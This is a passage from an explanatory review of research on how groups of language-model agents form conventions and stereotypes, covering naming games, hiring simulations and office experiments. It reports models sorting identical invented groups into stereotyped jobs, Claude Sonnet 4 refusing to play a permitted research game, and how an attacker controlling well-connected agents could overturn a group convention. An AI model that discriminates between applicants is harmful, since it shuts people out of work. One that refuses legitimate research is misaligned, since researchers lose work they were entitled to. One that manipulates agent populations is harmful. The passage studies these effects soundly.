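The first term represents agents leaving form *k*, since every game rewrites an agent's memory. The second adds up the agents arriving in it. An agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j* in proportion to how common the two memories are, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the first agent's memory then takes form *k*. The equation has no randomness, so a given starting point always leads to the same result.

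A group has settled on a convention when every agent remembers only one word. The tipping point between two words need not be an even split, so a group whose first choices are evenly divided may already be heading towards one of them. In a small group, chance can push the group past the tipping point early on. With 24 agents, the share choosing word A in the first round typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, it differs by about half a point, so the group settles on the word it was already heading towards.

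Sometimes a word is unstable even when everyone uses it, and a few deviations are enough to start the group moving towards the other word. Word B in the simplified example is unstable because any mismatch favours A. When Llama chose between "less" and "more", the analysis found that neither word was stable in a large group, and in the simulations large groups stayed mixed indefinitely.

Larger groups become more decisive only in some settings. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents could see what the whole population was choosing. The agents agreed only below a certain group size, which depended on the model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also measured how agents respond to the opinion of the whole group, in groups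 of 20 to 500. The pull of the majority stayed the same or grew slightly with group size, while the bias towards one opinion tended to shrink. The growing predictability that Flint and colleagues found may therefore depend on agents seeing only their own recent games.

Agreement in groups above the threshold may also not count as a convention. Anagnou and Salge argue that a norm must be arbitrary, like the side of the road people drive on, so that similar groups can end up with different ones. By that standard, a group of 24 may have a norm, but a group above the threshold does not, because every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. The agents still match one another's choices, but the model's policy in effect determines which word they settle on.

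### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

Once all agents remember only one word, they normally keep using it. Ashery and colleagues tested how stable this convention is by adding committed agents, which always used the other word, and counting how many it took to make the rest of the group switch.

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
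| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The collective bias also affected how easily groups gave up a convention. With the three Llama models, M was harder to dislodge than Q, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Claude groups, whose preference for M was doubtful, gave up either letter equally easily. Experiments with people have found that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention, and theoretical models give thresholds of 10% to 40%. The thresholds for different AI models are only roughly comparable, because Llama 3 was run only three times, with a larger group and a shorter memory. Groups of the other models had to switch within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

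In the simplified example, a large group that uses A gives it up only if committed B agents make up more than 2 − 1/*m* of the population. This threshold is a third if *m* is 60%, but only about 4% if *m* is 51%. With fewer committed agents, the group stays divided, as Ashery and colleagues also saw. But any number of committed A agents can overturn B, because every mismatch they cause turns more agents towards A.

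In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with simulated groups of 10,000 agents and the same eleven word pairs. When any two agents could meet, the median minority needed to overturn the favoured word was 16.6% for GPT-4o, 23.7% for Llama 3.1, 28.8% for Phi-4 and 43.5% for QwQ. For the less favoured word, the median ranged from 0.2% for Llama to 26.2% for Phi-4.

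In most real systems, some agents have many contacts and others only a few. Passaro and colleagues therefore also placed the agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. On the most uneven network, the median minority needed to change the convention was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random, 3% when they had the best-connected positions, and 35% when they had the worst-connected ones. An attacker who could choose which agents to control would need far fewer of them to change a convention.

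The network that determines which agents meet can change which word wins. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he" and any two agents could meet, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with larger groups. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The policy was the same in both cases, so a collective bias depends on the network as well as the model.

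Each of these groups used a single model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that groups that mix models adopt the stronger model's word. Its explanation is that language models tend to repeat the word that is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently. A model that repeats its word more consistently has some of the advantage of a committed agent, because its partners change their words more often than it does.

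### Why a preference for "her" or "his" is not yet a stereotype

Flint and colleagues took their word pairs from a benchmark that tests language models for stereotypes. In the naming game, however, the word "his" refers to nobody, so a group's preference for it is not in itself a prejudice in favour of men. An agent that answers "his" gains 100 points or loses 50, just as it would if it answered Q or M. It does not attribute any trait to men or women or treat anyone differently.

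The results would also make little sense as social attitudes. Llama and GPT-4o groups tended to settle on "African", "Mexican" and "gay" as well as on "his", and a group could settle on "he" instead of "she" merely because each agent had fewer neighbours. Flint and colleagues note that the words don't refer to anything outside the task and that agents might show different biases in more natural conversation. Single agents' first choices may still partly reflect how often the words occur in training text, which would be an inherited association with the word but not necessarily a belief about people.

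A researcher could test whether a convention of this kind affects the treatment of people by letting some groups settle on "her" and others on "his", then asking the agents to assess identical job applications from men and women. Flint and colleagues did not run such a test. The risk is easier to see when the convention is about people from the start. Suppose agents keeping a hospital's records must agree on a pronoun for surgeons whose sex is unknown. If the agents lean slightly towards "he" after mismatches, they could all end up writing "he", even if each agent alone would have started by choosing "he" and "she" equally often.

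## Can an agent invent a stereotype about groups that do not differ?

Unlike a favoured word in the naming game, a stereotype requires a judgement about people, which an agent can form from its experience of them. In an experiment, psychologists found that people can form false judgements from experience even when they bear no ill will and choose sensibly. Researchers have since run the same experiment on language models.

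### How sensible choices lead to a false impression

Suppose a clinic employs doctors from four universities. A new patient happens to see a graduate of one of them, is satisfied, and asks for graduates of that university from then on. Her good opinion of them is correct, but she never finds out that the other doctors are just as good. If a friend asks which university trains the best doctors, she will name that one.

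Bai and colleagues argued in 2022 that stereotypes can begin this way, without prejudice, poor reasoning or any real difference between groups. The patient must choose between exploiting (repeating what has worked) and exploring (trying something uncertain to learn about it). Exploring risks a bad appointment, so she does little of it. She soon corrects too high an opinion of a group because she keeps dealing with its members, but too low an opinion lasts because she avoids them and never collects the evidence that would correct it.

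Even a chooser that handles this trade-off well can form false impressions. The study's preprint, *Inaccurate Stereotypes from Rational Exploration*, shows this with Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The chooser keeps a range of plausible success rates for each group, draws one rate at random from each range, and picks the group with the highest draw.

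A simple case shows how quickly the choices narrow. Take four groups and a chooser that at first considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. If one group succeeds *n* times in a row while the other three remain untried, the chance that the chooser picks the same group again is

P(same group) = (n + 1) / (n + 4)

The chooser has a 25% chance of picking a given group at the start. That chance rises to 40% after one success with the group, 57% after three and 79% after ten. By then the chooser estimates that the familiar group succeeds about 92% of the time and each of the others 50%, although all four may succeed equally often. Two online experiments with 2,404 people reproduced the effect.

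### Forty vacancies in an invented city

In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) used a hiring game to test whether limited exploration could also produce mixed stereotypes, such as "kind but inept". Wu and colleagues then had language models play the game, in a paper first posted in November 2025 and given as a talk at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in July 2026.

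The player is a hiring consultant to the mayor of Toma City, whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The city has 20 kinds of job, five for each combination of warmth and competence. Doctors and teachers count as warm and competent, lawyers and bankers as competent but less warm, childcare aides and receptionists as warm but less competent, and janitors and dishwashers as neither. In each of 40 rounds, the player sees one vacancy and one new applicant from each group, picks an applicant, and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. Each success earns one point. The player does not know that every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job.

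The Chinese columnist 快刀青衣 (2026), in *AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见*, describes the paper's illustration of the game's opening rounds. In round 1, the model picks the Aima applicant for a teaching job, and the hire fails. In round 2, the job is garbage collector. The model's output includes a guess that Aimas may be better suited to manual work, and it picks the Aima again. This hire succeeds, and the output then states that the model now knows what Aimas are good at. In round 3, the job is doctor, and the model picks the Reku.

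Suppose that the Reku doctor succeeds and that the next two vacancies are for a psychiatrist and a janitor. A Reku has already succeeded in a job similar to psychiatrist, and an Aima in one similar to janitor, so the model picks from the same groups again. Each new hire has a 90% chance of succeeding, which would seem to confirm the model's choice. The Aima teacher's failure was a one-in-ten accident, but it helped determine which group the model would consider for professional jobs. On average, only about four in 40 hires fail, so few results contradict a pattern once it has formed.

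Each kind of job comes up only about twice in a game, so a model has to generalise from one job to similar ones to send Rekus into medicine and teaching as a whole. The instructions make this easier than it would be in a real city, because they list the jobs in four blocks that match the four types and include the statement that jobs "may require different kinds of skills". Applicants also differ only in their group name, so a model has no other basis for choosing between them.

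### Scoring the employer

Wu and colleagues measured the sorting with a stratification index, which is based on entropy. With four types of job, it is

SI = 2 − average entropy of the groups' hires

The researchers then average the result over all the runs. Suppose that a model hires ten Tufas, eight of them for jobs in the doctor's category, one in the lawyer's, one in the childcare aide's and none in the janitor's. Their entropy is

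H = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.26 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.92 bits

so the Tufas contribute 2 − 0.92 = 1.08. A group with all its members in one type of job would contribute 2, and one spread evenly would contribute 0.

An employer who hired at random would have an average entropy of about 1.75 bits, which gives an index of 0.25. The index would not be 0 because ten hires are too few for random choices to even out. The researchers' own random assignments also scored 0.25, and this is the chance baseline for the game.

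The index alone cannot show whether two groups went into different jobs or crowded into the same ones. A second measure, between-group divergence, compares the groups in pairs. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

If ten Wekis split 0, 1, 1, 8 across the same four types, pooling them with the Tufas gives an even mixture with an entropy of 1.72 bits. Subtracting the average entropy of the two groups, 0.92 bits, leaves a divergence of 0.80 bits. If the Wekis had split 8, 1, 1, 0 like the Tufas, the divergence would be 0, even though each group would be just as concentrated. The paper's appendix refers to the square root of this quantity, so it is safer to compare the paper's published values with one another than with this example.

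The third measure, the group assignment stochasticity index, makes the same comparison for a single group between two runs. A low value means that the group got similar jobs each time, which would suggest that the model already associated the group with those jobs. An employer who gave each group its own type of job, but drew lots before each run to decide which type, would score about 0.75, because a group would get the same type in a quarter of the comparisons and a different type in the rest.

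### How strictly the models sorted

Wu's team tested 14 ordinary language models and two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The team prompted the ordinary models either to answer directly or to write out their reasoning first, and ran 30 games with each combination of model and prompt style. The "frontier" models in the results were the most advanced the team tested from each family, though not always the most capable the developer offered, and all are now well behind the best.

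| Employer | Stratification index | Ten hires with a similar score |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 5, 2, 2, 1 |
| People | 0.84 | 7, 2, 1, 0 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 | 7, 2, 1, 0 |
| Frontier models, on average | 1.39 | 8, 2, 0, 0 or 9, 1, 0, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 9, 1, 0, 0 or 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| OpenAI o3, a reasoning model | 1.83 | 9, 1, 0, 0 or 10, 0, 0, 0 |

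The human figure comes from 200 American online workers who played the same game for Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.79 to 0.89. The employers ranked in the same order on between-group divergence, which was 0.29 for random assignment, 0.56 for people and 0.69 on average for the frontier models. The main figures stayed the same when the paper was revised. 快刀青衣 gives the same averages of 1.39 and 0.84 from the version presented at ICML, and *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that o3 still sorted the groups most severely.

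The sorting also appeared outside Toma City. The researchers asked models to resettle refugees in Canadian cities and to place conscripts in military camps. Neither task awarded points for success. The average index was 1.13 for the refugees and 1.26 for the conscripts. In the refugee version, the four groups were real but very small peoples of Siberia and the Caucasus, about whom a model is unlikely to have learned stereotypes. Both prompts again arranged the options in four visible blocks, by region or by branch of the army, so these tests don't show what a model would do if it had to form its own categories.

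### Did the models start without a preference?

Sorting this strict cannot be luck, but it could still come from an association the models already had, such as between "Tufa" and doctors. The main evidence against this is that the same group often got different jobs in different games. The frontier models averaged 0.52 on the stochasticity index, which measures this variation, compared with 0.47 for people.

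For comparison, the researchers ran GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and with jobs that people stereotypically associate with each group. The models sorted about as strictly as before, with indices between 1.21 and 1.52, but the stochasticity index fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, which means the models mostly sent the same groups to the same jobs each time.

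One of the strictest employers, Claude Sonnet 4 answering directly, fits the inherited pattern better than the average suggests. It scored only 0.30 for variation between runs, which is no higher than the top of the range for real racial groups and far below the 0.75 that an employer would score by sorting strictly but at random. The same model scored 0.61 when it wrote out its reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also tried to measure the models' starting preferences directly. They gave each model a single vacancy with no history, repeated this 20 times for each of the 20 jobs, and pooled the 400 choices. The resulting indices ranged from 0.026 to 0.234. Because all were below 0.25, the researchers concluded that the models began with no association between groups and jobs.

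However, 0.25 is the chance baseline for a game of 40 hires. With 400 choices spread evenly over the four groups, random assignment would average only about 0.02. Qwen 2.5-72B was close to that when it reasoned in writing, and Gemini was fairly close with both prompts, but the models that answered directly mostly scored well above it. Claude had the highest score, 0.234, with the prompt that made its sorting so repetitive. These figures are consistent with a preference but don't prove one, because a model that hardly ever picked some of the groups would also score above 0.02, as a small number of hires is rarely spread evenly.

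The case for an emergent bias is therefore strongest for Gemini, which started near chance, sorted strictly and varied as much as almost any model from game to game. For Claude without written reasoning, early results may have magnified a slight initial lean, much as repeated mismatches did with Llama's letters in the naming game. Even then, feedback during the game must account for most of the difference between Claude's starting index of 0.234 and 1.79.

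### Why newer models sorted more

In every family the researchers tested, newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. The trend is reversed on BBQ, a benchmark that tests for familiar social biases with separate questions, so the models that looked fairer on BBQ produced more segregated cities.

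Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. A weak model may choose more or less at random, while a strong one infers from a Reku's success as a doctor that another Reku would make a good psychiatrist. The Claude figures fit that explanation. An eighth of 1.79 is about 0.22, so Claude 3 Haiku hired roughly as a random employer would. It may have treated the groups evenly because it made little use of the history, in which case it would probably have missed real differences too.

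"Precise" is a generous word for these inferences, though, because they are wrong in this game. An employer learns almost nothing about a group with a 90% success rate from one or two successes. A safer claim is that stronger models make more use of the evidence they have. The researchers did not test why these models fail to allow for how little evidence there is. The comparison also includes no models from after 2025, so it cannot show whether the trend has continued.

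### What made the sorting weaker

Written reasoning lowered the index for most frontier models, but the drop was often too small to rule out chance, and only Qwen reached the human range. GPT-4o and Gemini still scored 1.11 and 1.42 when run in ReAct, an agent framework in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool.

The researchers then raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 1.5. Hiring became significantly more varied only for Qwen, whose index fell to 0.91. The change has little effect when one answer is already very likely, since an option with a probability of 99% out of two at a temperature of 1 still has about 95% at 1.5. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the higher temperature turned their output into gibberish within ten rounds.

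Lowering every applicant's chance of success from 90% to 10% had a larger effect, because an employer whose hires keep failing has a reason to try someone else. The index fell below the random baseline for GPT-4o answering directly and for Claude with written reasoning. For Llama 4 Maverick, it fell to 0.31 with written reasoning but stayed at 1.23 without it, which means the model still sorted strictly even though nine in ten hires failed. A city where almost nobody can do any job is also unrealistic. The researchers then kept the groups equal but used GPT-4o's own estimates of how many people could succeed in each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%. GPT-4o's index rose again to 0.82, or 0.60 with written reasoning.

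More information about each applicant also helped. In the refugee task, adding each person's age lowered the average index by 0.43, adding education lowered it by 0.59, and adding both lowered it by 0.70, though Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7. The researchers also tested details that should not matter. Hair colour lowered the index by 0.25, tattoo shape by 0.44, and the two together by 0.42. The researchers conclude that relevant details work better. Age and education together did lower the index more than hair colour and tattoo shape together, but tattoo shape alone lowered it about as much as age alone.

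Those reductions may also hide a shift to sorting people by age or education. The researchers assigned both at random, and the index counts only sorting by ethnic group. A model would therefore score as fairer if it stopped sending the Udi to the north and began sending everyone without a high-school diploma there.

Three appeals to fairness each reduced the sorting in some models, but none did so reliably. The researchers added "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions, described the city as one that values diversity, or told the model that it valued equality and fairness. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play at all after the statement about its own values.

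A bonus for variety worked far better. The instructions announced that the mayor would pay extra for variety, and that the extra pay would shrink each time the player hired from a group it had already hired for that job. The researchers calculated the bonus for each hire as

bonus = 1 / (1 + k)

where *k* is the number of earlier hires from the same group in the same type of job. The first Aima in a professional job therefore earns an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point.

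Nearly every model then scored below both the random baseline and people playing for the same bonus; Gemini was the exception. A model can score below random assignment by rotating among the groups. If it fills ten vacancies of one type with three, three, two and two members of the four groups, the split is more even than random assignment would usually produce.

The bonus is large enough to explain much of this. A model that always gives each group the same type of job collects about 12 bonus points in 40 rounds, while one that rotates evenly collects about 27. The hires bring in 36 points on average either way. The same incentive would do harm where groups did differ in training or experience. When the researchers tested a city in which each group was suited to a different type of job, the bonus lowered the success rate. An employer would have to know in advance that the groups were equal,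 which the model failed to find out.

### A belief or a habit?

The sorting may not mean that a model thinks worse of any group. When every applicant has a 90% chance of success, a model earns the same 36 points on average whether it rotates the groups, hires at random or reserves medicine for the Reku, so it loses no points on average by repeating a choice. An employer could regard all four groups as equally good, keep hiring the Reku for medical jobs because the last one worked out, and still score close to 2.

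There is direct evidence that the human players formed beliefs about the groups as well as a routine, because after the game they rated some groups as more competent or more caring than others. Wu's team did not publish such ratings for the models in the standard game. The models did stereotype by a behavioural test, since every applicant was new and they treated applicants according to what others with the same label had done. That behaviour alone does not show that a model expects an Aima to make a bad doctor.

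Some of the results suggest that the model forms beliefs about the groups. The sorting extended across similar jobs, which would not happen if the model only repeated the last successful choice for each job. The sorting usually weakened when hires began to fail. In the paper's illustration, the model's output includes an explicit claim about what Aimas are good at. But a simple rule would also respond to outcomes if it stayed with a group after a success in one type of job and switched after a failure. And a model's written reasons may be an explanation produced because the prompt asks for one.

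A change in hiring under the variety bonus does not show that a model's beliefs have changed. Suppose a model believes that Rekus succeed in professional jobs 90% of the time and Aimas only 50%, and it has already hired two Rekus for these jobs. A third Reku is worth 1.23 points (0.9 plus a bonus of 0.33), while the first Aima is worth 1.5 (0.5 plus a bonus of 1). The model would therefore hire the Aima even if it still believed that Rekus were more likely to succeed.

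Wu and colleagues did ask models for an opinion in one variation of the game, in which the groups really differed. Each group had a 90% success rate in one type of job and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini which group was most likely to succeed at a given job. The models named the best group 26.3% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and the worst group 23.3% of the time. Doubling the number of rounds made no significant difference.

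This was a hard test for any player. With 40 hires spread evenly over four groups and four types of job, each combination gets two or three, too few to reliably tell a 90% success rate from a 75% one. A player who explored evenly and named the group with the best record would be right only about a third of the time. With 80 rounds, that player would be right nearly 40% of the time, so the models' failure to improve is more informative than their first score. It suggests that they spent the extra rounds on groups they already favoured.

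The researchers scored those answers against the true success rates. Comparing them with the models' own hiring would have been a better test of belief, because a model that hired mainly Rekus as doctors and then named the Reku as the best doctors would at least have been consistent. An easier test would be to add a small bonus for hiring an Aima in the standard game. If an extra 0.05 points were enough to make a model abandon the Reku, it could hardly have expected Aimas to do much worse. If it took half a point, the model would be acting on a strong but false expectation that Aimas would do worse.

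The difference may not matter much to the applicants. An Aima whom the employer never considers for medicine is shut out whether the employer has a low opinion of Aimas or is just following a routine.

This game also has only one decision-maker, so it is not an agent society. The Tufa and the Aima are names in a prompt. They cannot object, look for another employer or gain experience from their jobs, and their chance of success stays at 90% however long the model goes without choosing them. No other agent learns what the model concludes about them either. By contrast, the workers in Guo and Xu's simulated office, which draws on the same psychology, are also agents and can pass on their opinions.

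## Do agents that work together form stereotypes of one another?

In an office experiment posted in August 2025, Guo and Xu concluded that agents form stereotypes of their colleagues even when nothing distinguishes the colleagues at the start, and that the stereotypes grow stronger once one agent can assign the work. The experiment gives fair evidence that having a supervisor affects stereotyping. The evidence that stereotypes form without a supervisor is much weaker, because chance could produce many of the same numbers.

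### From random tasks to a supervisor

In the first phase, the numbered agents had no set goal. In each round, they did random tasks, the results were announced, and the agents sent messages. At the end of the phase, they held a public discussion and each wrote an assessment of every colleague. Another model turned these assessments into two lists, one of the jobs that suited each agent and one of the agents that suited each job.

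Some runs had a second phase, in which a supervisor agent read the whole history and assigned the jobs. Every agent still had an 80% chance of success in every job. The supervisor therefore could not improve results by matching agents to jobs, and any belief that one agent suited a job better than another was false.

Guo and Xu propose that early luck, reputation and assignment reinforce one another. Suppose person_4 fails at counselling in round one and succeeds at driving in round two. A colleague remarks that person_4 is good with vehicles. The supervisor reads the remark along with the results and gives person_4 another delivery. It has an 80% chance of going well, which would strengthen the case for giving person_4 the next one. Person_4 seldom gets a second chance at counselling, so nothing corrects the first impression, much as in the hiring game. Such a loop would usually have a starting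 point, since in a team of six, for example, at least one agent fails in the opening round about 74% of the time.

The loop is incomplete without the supervisor. In the random phase, agents can form opinions and pass them on, but those opinions don't affect the next task.

### Scoring the office

Guo and Xu measured the results with four indices. The role stereotyping index (RSI) is meant to show how strongly agents associate roles with particular categories:

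RSI = (C_max / C_total) × ln N

C_max is the highest category score, C_total is the sum of all the scores, and N is the number of categories. If the categories are the four job types, the index ranges from 0.35, when all four have the same score, to 1.39, when one type has the entire total.

The group bias coefficient (GBC) is the measure of agreement among colleagues that combines the agreement ratio, AR, with the normalised entropy of the ratings, NE:

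GBC = AR × (1 − NE)

The competence attribution index (CAI) compares the average rating for high-competence jobs, H, with the average for low-competence jobs, L, and divides by the largest possible difference, R:

CAI = |H − L| / R

Finally, the stereotype intensity index (SII) treats normalised warmth, W, and competence, C, as coordinates on a map and measures the distance from its zero point:

SII = √(W² + C²) / (2√2)

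| Index | Average over all runs | Random assignment | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role stereotyping | 0.79 | About 0.7 | About 0.9 |
| Group bias | 0.55 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Competence attribution | 0.22 | 0.16–0.22 | 0.24–0.26 |
| Stereotype intensity | 0.41 | Generally lower | Generally higher, especially after round 16 |

The indices lack an obvious value that would indicate no stereotyping. Agreement can be high because every agent has read the same announcements of successes and failures, even if no agent has influenced another. The competence index ignores the sign of differences, so random variation in the ratings always pushes it above zero. It also compares jobs rather than individual colleagues, so an agent that rates managers as more competent than janitors may be repeating a familiar view of those occupations without having formed an opinion of person_4 in particular.

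The intensity index has a similar problem. Depending on how Guo and Xu normalised the ratings, a team could score well above zero by politely describing every member as equally warm and competent.

The comparison with demographic descriptions is better evidence, but only that the numbered agents started without strong inherited biases. Its highest score was 0.52, for Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, as a data scientist. Its lowest was 0.06, for Esperanza Morales, a 32-year-old woman with long dark hair, as a janitor. These scores are for different jobs, so they don't show that agents preferred one person to the other.

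### How much would luck produce?

Luck alone can make agents look specialised within a single run, so the role index needs a chance baseline. The paper gives none, but a rough calculation, which is not Guo and Xu's own, shows how high it could be. Suppose the index counts the tasks an agent has done, and an agent has done eight random tasks across four equally likely job types. A perfectly even record would contain two of each, but that happens only 4% of the time. On average, the most common type makes up 44% of the tasks. The expected index is then

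0.44 × ln 4 ≈ 0.61

If an office assigned work at random and nobody in it held any opinions, the score would thus reach most of the reported 0.79. This baseline depends heavily on how many items each score includes.

| Items counted | Expected share of the most common type | Expected role index |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 0.74 |
| 8 | 44% | 0.61 |
| 16 | 38% | 0.53 |
| 40 | 33% | 0.46 |

The 0.79 average also includes runs with a supervisor. The average for random assignment, about 0.7, is the fairer comparison. Scores based on five random items each would average almost exactly that. Guo and Xu also point out that more than three-quarters of their runs scored above 0.6, but with four random tasks, about nine in ten agents would score above 0.6 by chance.

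This doesn't prove that the result is luck, because Guo and Xu do not state what a category score counts or how many agents or runs they used. The score might count tasks performed, jobs that colleagues recommended, or ratings. If it counts recommendations, the baseline for the index would depend on how many jobs each colleague named and on the fact that all the colleagues had seen the same results. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether 0.7 is high.

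A better test would compare the agents' opinions with the record they were based on. Suppose half of person_4's eight tasks were deliveries and the rest were split two, one and one among the other job types. The record has an index of 0.69. If colleagues recommend jobs in the same proportions, their opinions only reflect how the tasks happened to be assigned. If they all recommend only driving, the index doubles to 1.39, and the agents have exaggerated the record. Repeating the run without conversation would then show whether talking increased the exaggeration.

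Guo and Xu found similar scores for agents running on GPT, Claude, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemini models, and they suggest a common mechanism. But an index with a high chance baseline would also give similar scores across models, so the similarity alone doesn't show that agents form stereotypes.

### Does a supervisor make it worse?

Comparing random assignment with the supervisor is more informative because both conditions use the same indices. With four job types, a rise in the role index from 0.7 to 0.9 means the largest share grew from about 50% to 65%. The supervisor seems to have treated agents with identical abilities as if they were suited to different work.

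The rise doesn't show that the other agents became more prejudiced. If the supervisor gives person_4 mostly deliveries, colleagues who describe its record accurately will associate it with driving. A useful control would be to assign each agent a fixed type of work at random and check whether colleagues' opinions became equally lopsided. The supervised phase also always followed a random one, so the extra history may account for some of the difference.

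Guo and Xu report that the gap in the role index widened in longer runs, which fits the proposed loop. But the chance baseline falls as tasks accumulate, so the gap could widen even if the supervisor just kept giving each agent the same kind of work as before.

No one appears to have repeated the office experiment, but several studies from 2026 test parts of the loop. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, come closest to testing the supervisor's role. Six initially identical agents competed over 25 days for three cybersecurity tasks a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units of the energy they needed to keep going. The agents held elections in all 12 worlds. In six worlds the winner assigned the tasks, and in the other six the winner had only a title and the software assigned tasks at random.

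Inequality was 0.085 higher when the elected agent assigned the work, on a scale where 0 means complete equality. If control over assignment made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in 40. Little of the increase came from the number of tasks each agent received, where inequality rose by 0.020. Inequality in energy rose by 0.149. The elected agents also gave themselves more of the work, which reflects self-interest more than their opinion of other agents.

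The longest any agent went without a task was about a day and a half shorter under an elected assigner than under random assignment. This is evidence against the idea that a supervisor will inevitably shut some agents out. However, the tasks were all of one broad kind, so Zhang and Shang could not test whether a supervisor sorts agents into different types of job, as the supervisor in Guo and Xu's study seemed to do.

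Agents that can choose their own work may not need a supervisor to specialise. In the village that Ji and colleagues simulated, agents with balanced skills scored 0.972 on a measure of how fixed the division of labour had become, and agents with different skills scored only slightly higher, at 0.985.

### From one failure to a lasting opinion

Early luck becomes a reputation only if an agent draws a conclusion from it that affects later decisions. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this step with tools in place of colleagues. Each of 256 invented scenarios involved a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one was more reliable. In the key condition, the better tool had just failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that failure, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the log before choosing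 a tool for the next run.

The models picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note took its place. All of them had seen the same log and knew about the failure, so the lesson itself caused the difference. The effect was clear in six of the 11 models, and small or absent in the Claude and GPT models.

The lesson also had a smaller effect when the log stated that failures were independent of one another (about 4 percentage points) than when it did not (18 points). Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed is not obviously a mistake, since the tool might be broken. An agent in an office could reason the same way about a colleague who has just failed.

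A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no such effect. If agents treat colleagues as they treat tools, early failures would affect reputations more than early successes. The effect could also be larger in an office, where a colleague's record has a handful of results instead of hundreds. But a small change to the instructions helped. When Nakayashiki gave the models the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and asked them to say so if nothing needed to change, they chose the worse tool only 3.1% of the time.

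Early attention can also lead to more attention. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), which examines how teams of agents divide up their work, reports that claims other agents had already taken up attracted further work more often than a null baseline would predict, and that the agents behind those claims stayed central. This finding is about claims in a discussion rather than anyone's suitability for a job, but the study includes the comparison with chance that the office experiment lacks.

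### A judge that nearly always found stereotypes

Guo and Xu also had a language model read the record of each run and report on how stereotypes had developed. A second model then used the report and other records to identify whether stereotypes were present and which kinds. This method found stereotypes in 99% of the Claude runs and 100% of the runs with every other family of models. It found "strong" stereotypes in 90–97% of runs, depending on the model.

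Runs without a supervisor scored 100% for all five families, and the Claude runs with a supervisor scored 98%. Scores this close to the maximum cannot show whether a supervisor makes stereotypes more common. Stereotypes may form in every office, or the judge may find them in every record whether or not they are there. Asking for a report on how stereotypes developed may have biased the judge towards finding them.

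To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need to know how often the judge answers yes when there is nothing to find. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic. If a share θ of the runs really contain stereotypes, the expected share of "yes" answers is

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of runs with stereotypes that the judge correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of runs without stereotypes that it correctly identifies as having none. A judge with 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity reports stereotypes in every run, whatever θ is.

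Some AI judges say "yes" too readily. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check feedback on students' computer programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would report stereotypes in 75% of runs if none had any, and in 96% if all of them did. A high "yes" rate can therefore be weak evidence of stereotypes, though these rates can't be used to correct Guo and Xu's figures because checking feedback on code is a different task.

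Guo and Xu do not report testing their judge on runs without stereotypes. AI judges can pass such tests. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), three judge set-ups each compared 40 pairs of identical texts and correctly called every pair a tie. To test Guo and Xu's judge, a researcher could shuffle the office agents' numbers after every round, so that no agent had a consistent history or reputation, and give the judge those records. If it still found stereotypes in nearly all of them, its original verdicts would not be evidence that stereotypes had formed.

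### A stereotype or a reputation?

Even a well-tested judge would have to decide what counts as a stereotype. If colleagues think person_4 suits driving because its deliveries went well, they are relying on its own record, so they have given it a reputation rather than a stereotype, even if that reputation is false.

Agents can form reputations. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) describes agents that remembered earlier games while repeatedly playing Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The agents described the same player differently depending on which side that player had really been on.

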